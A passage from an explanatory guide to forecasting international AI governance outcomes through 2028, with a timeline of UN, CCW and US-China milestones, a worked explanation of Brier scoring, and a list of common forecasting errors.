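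| December 2026 | The full General Assembly votes on its committees' drafts | Whether support for the Russian AI draft grows or shrinks |
| 1 January 2027 | A new UN secretary-general takes office | A call for treaty negotiations, with a date |
| 3 January 2027 | The new US Congress takes office | A bill that requires companies to report large training runs |
| 2027 | CCW experts meet for ten days in Geneva | Agreement on prohibitions, or an early deadlock |
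| 2027 | Second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York | Governments recruiting sponsors for a convention |
| September to December 2027 | General Assembly session | A draft mandate on AI in general or on autonomous weapons |
| Autumn 2027 | Chinese Communist Party's 21st National Congress | New officials in charge of AI or of relations with Washington |
| November 2027 | Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Vietnam | A Trump-Xi meeting with AI on the agenda |
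| January 2028 | Taiwan's presidential election | A crisis that interrupts US-China contacts |
| 2028 | CCW experts meet for another ten days and report | A recommendation for a binding protocol |
| September to December 2028 | General Assembly session, the last before the deadline | A vote on a mandate |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | A push for a deal before Trump leaves, or a decision to wait |
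| Late 2028 | CCW members consider the experts' report | Adoption of a protocol or a mandate |
| 31 December 2028 | Deadline for all three questions | |

The Miami meeting is the nearest opportunity, but trade may leave little time for AI. AsiaOne reports that the leaders will probably be left to decide there on tariff cuts and the future of their countries' tariff truce, which is due to expire in January. A statement on tariffs that left out AI should therefore change the forecast very little.

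António Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 after ten years as UN secretary-general. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical for AI governance and credits him with much of the UN's work on the subject. A secretary-general can draw attention to a proposal but has no vote on it, and governments missed the 2026 deadline that Guterres set for starting talks on autonomous weapons. The appointment alone should move the UN and weapons forecasts by one or two percentage points at most.

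The CCW members' decision, the Assembly's votes and the American election could all fall within a few weeks of one another in the last two months of 2028, so a quiet October may not settle the weapons question. It would matter more for the US-China question, because two governments that hadn't named negotiators by then would have little time left to hold a formal session.

### Scoring the forecasts

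The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast as a decimal and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The next table scores three forecasters on the US-China question. The last column shows the score each would get on average if the true chance were 12%.

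| Forecast | Score if no talks open | Score if talks open | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.116 |
| 12% | 0.0144 | 0.7744 | 0.106 |
| 40% | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.184 |

The forecaster who said 12% has the best expected score, because the rule is designed so that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting a number they do not believe. But that forecaster will not come first under either outcome, because the 2% forecast scores slightly better if no talks open and the 40% forecast scores much better if they do.

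One result is therefore weak evidence of who judged well. Neither a "yes" nor a "no" in 2028 would show that the 12% estimate was wrong. Separating good forecasters from lucky ones requires their scores on dozens of questions, including smaller ones that resolve sooner, such as whether the dialogue will meet by a given date or whether any state will circulate a draft UN resolution on an AI treaty.

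Averaging the score over time rewards people who update well. Suppose talks do open at the end of the period. A forecaster who stayed at 12% for all 25 months would score 0.77. Another who raised the forecast to 41% for the last seven months would score

(18 × 0.7744 + 7 × 0.3481) ÷ 25 = 0.66.

That is still poor, but it is better than ignoring the evidence.

### Common errors and how to recognise them

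The most common mistake is to count dialogue as negotiation. Forecasters who make it raise their forecast after every meeting between officials, whatever was discussed. If a forecaster had multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each of the autumn's announcements (the dialogue, the incident channel, the military AI understanding and the "minimum guardrails"), an initial 7% would have become 28% before anyone had proposed a text. Forecasters can avoid this by asking what document the officials are drafting and whether it would be binding.

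Forecasters also change the question midway, often without noticing. Someone might estimate the chance of US-China talks on a binding treaty, then defend the number by pointing to UN resolutions, voluntary company standards or a treaty among European states. News coverage makes this easy, as the differing reports of November's decision on autonomous weapons showed. Forecasters can spot the change if they write down the parties, subject, legal status, deadline and the event that would settle the question before they look at the news.

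Multiplying dependent steps as if they were independent usually produces a number that is far too small. Suppose talks require an American offer, a Chinese acceptance and a first session, and a forecaster gives each a 30% chance when thinking about it alone. Multiplying them gives 0.027, or about 3%. But an American president would seldom make a formal offer without private signs that Beijing was interested, and a government that had accepted would probably attend. If the later steps each have an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is

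0.30 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.19.

For this reason, a long chain of steps that ends in a tiny probability deserves suspicion. The probability given to each step should assume that all the earlier steps have happened.

Forecasters' preferences can also bias their estimates. People who think a treaty is necessary to prevent a catastrophe may give it a high chance because the alternative is frightening, and those who think it would be harmful may dismiss it too quickly. One sign of this bias is that someone's forecast closely matches their view of whether a treaty would be good. Another is that they can't name any evidence that would make them lower it. One remedy is to compare estimates with someone who has the opposite preference but uses the same definition. If the estimates still differ widely, comparing the inputs will show where the two people disagree.

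A final error is to assume that AI will progress slowly. Forecasters make this error when they estimate the chance of a shock from the damage that older models did, or when they treat a survey from early or mid-2026 as up to date. Raising the chance of a major trigger from 40% to 60% to allow for still faster progress would raise the US-China forecast from 12% to 17%. The 40% already includes a doubling to account for fast progress, so a forecaster who wants to go higher needs evidence that the doubling was too small.

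A forecaster who expects very fast AI progress should raise the chance of a trigger with some confidence, but be much less sure which way to move the chance of talks after one. Faster AI progress does not make governments act faster. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in Geneva, according to the Associated Press. Rapid progress could even make talks less likely after a trigger, if one country thought it was about to win or if monitoring methods became obsolete before negotiators could agree on them.
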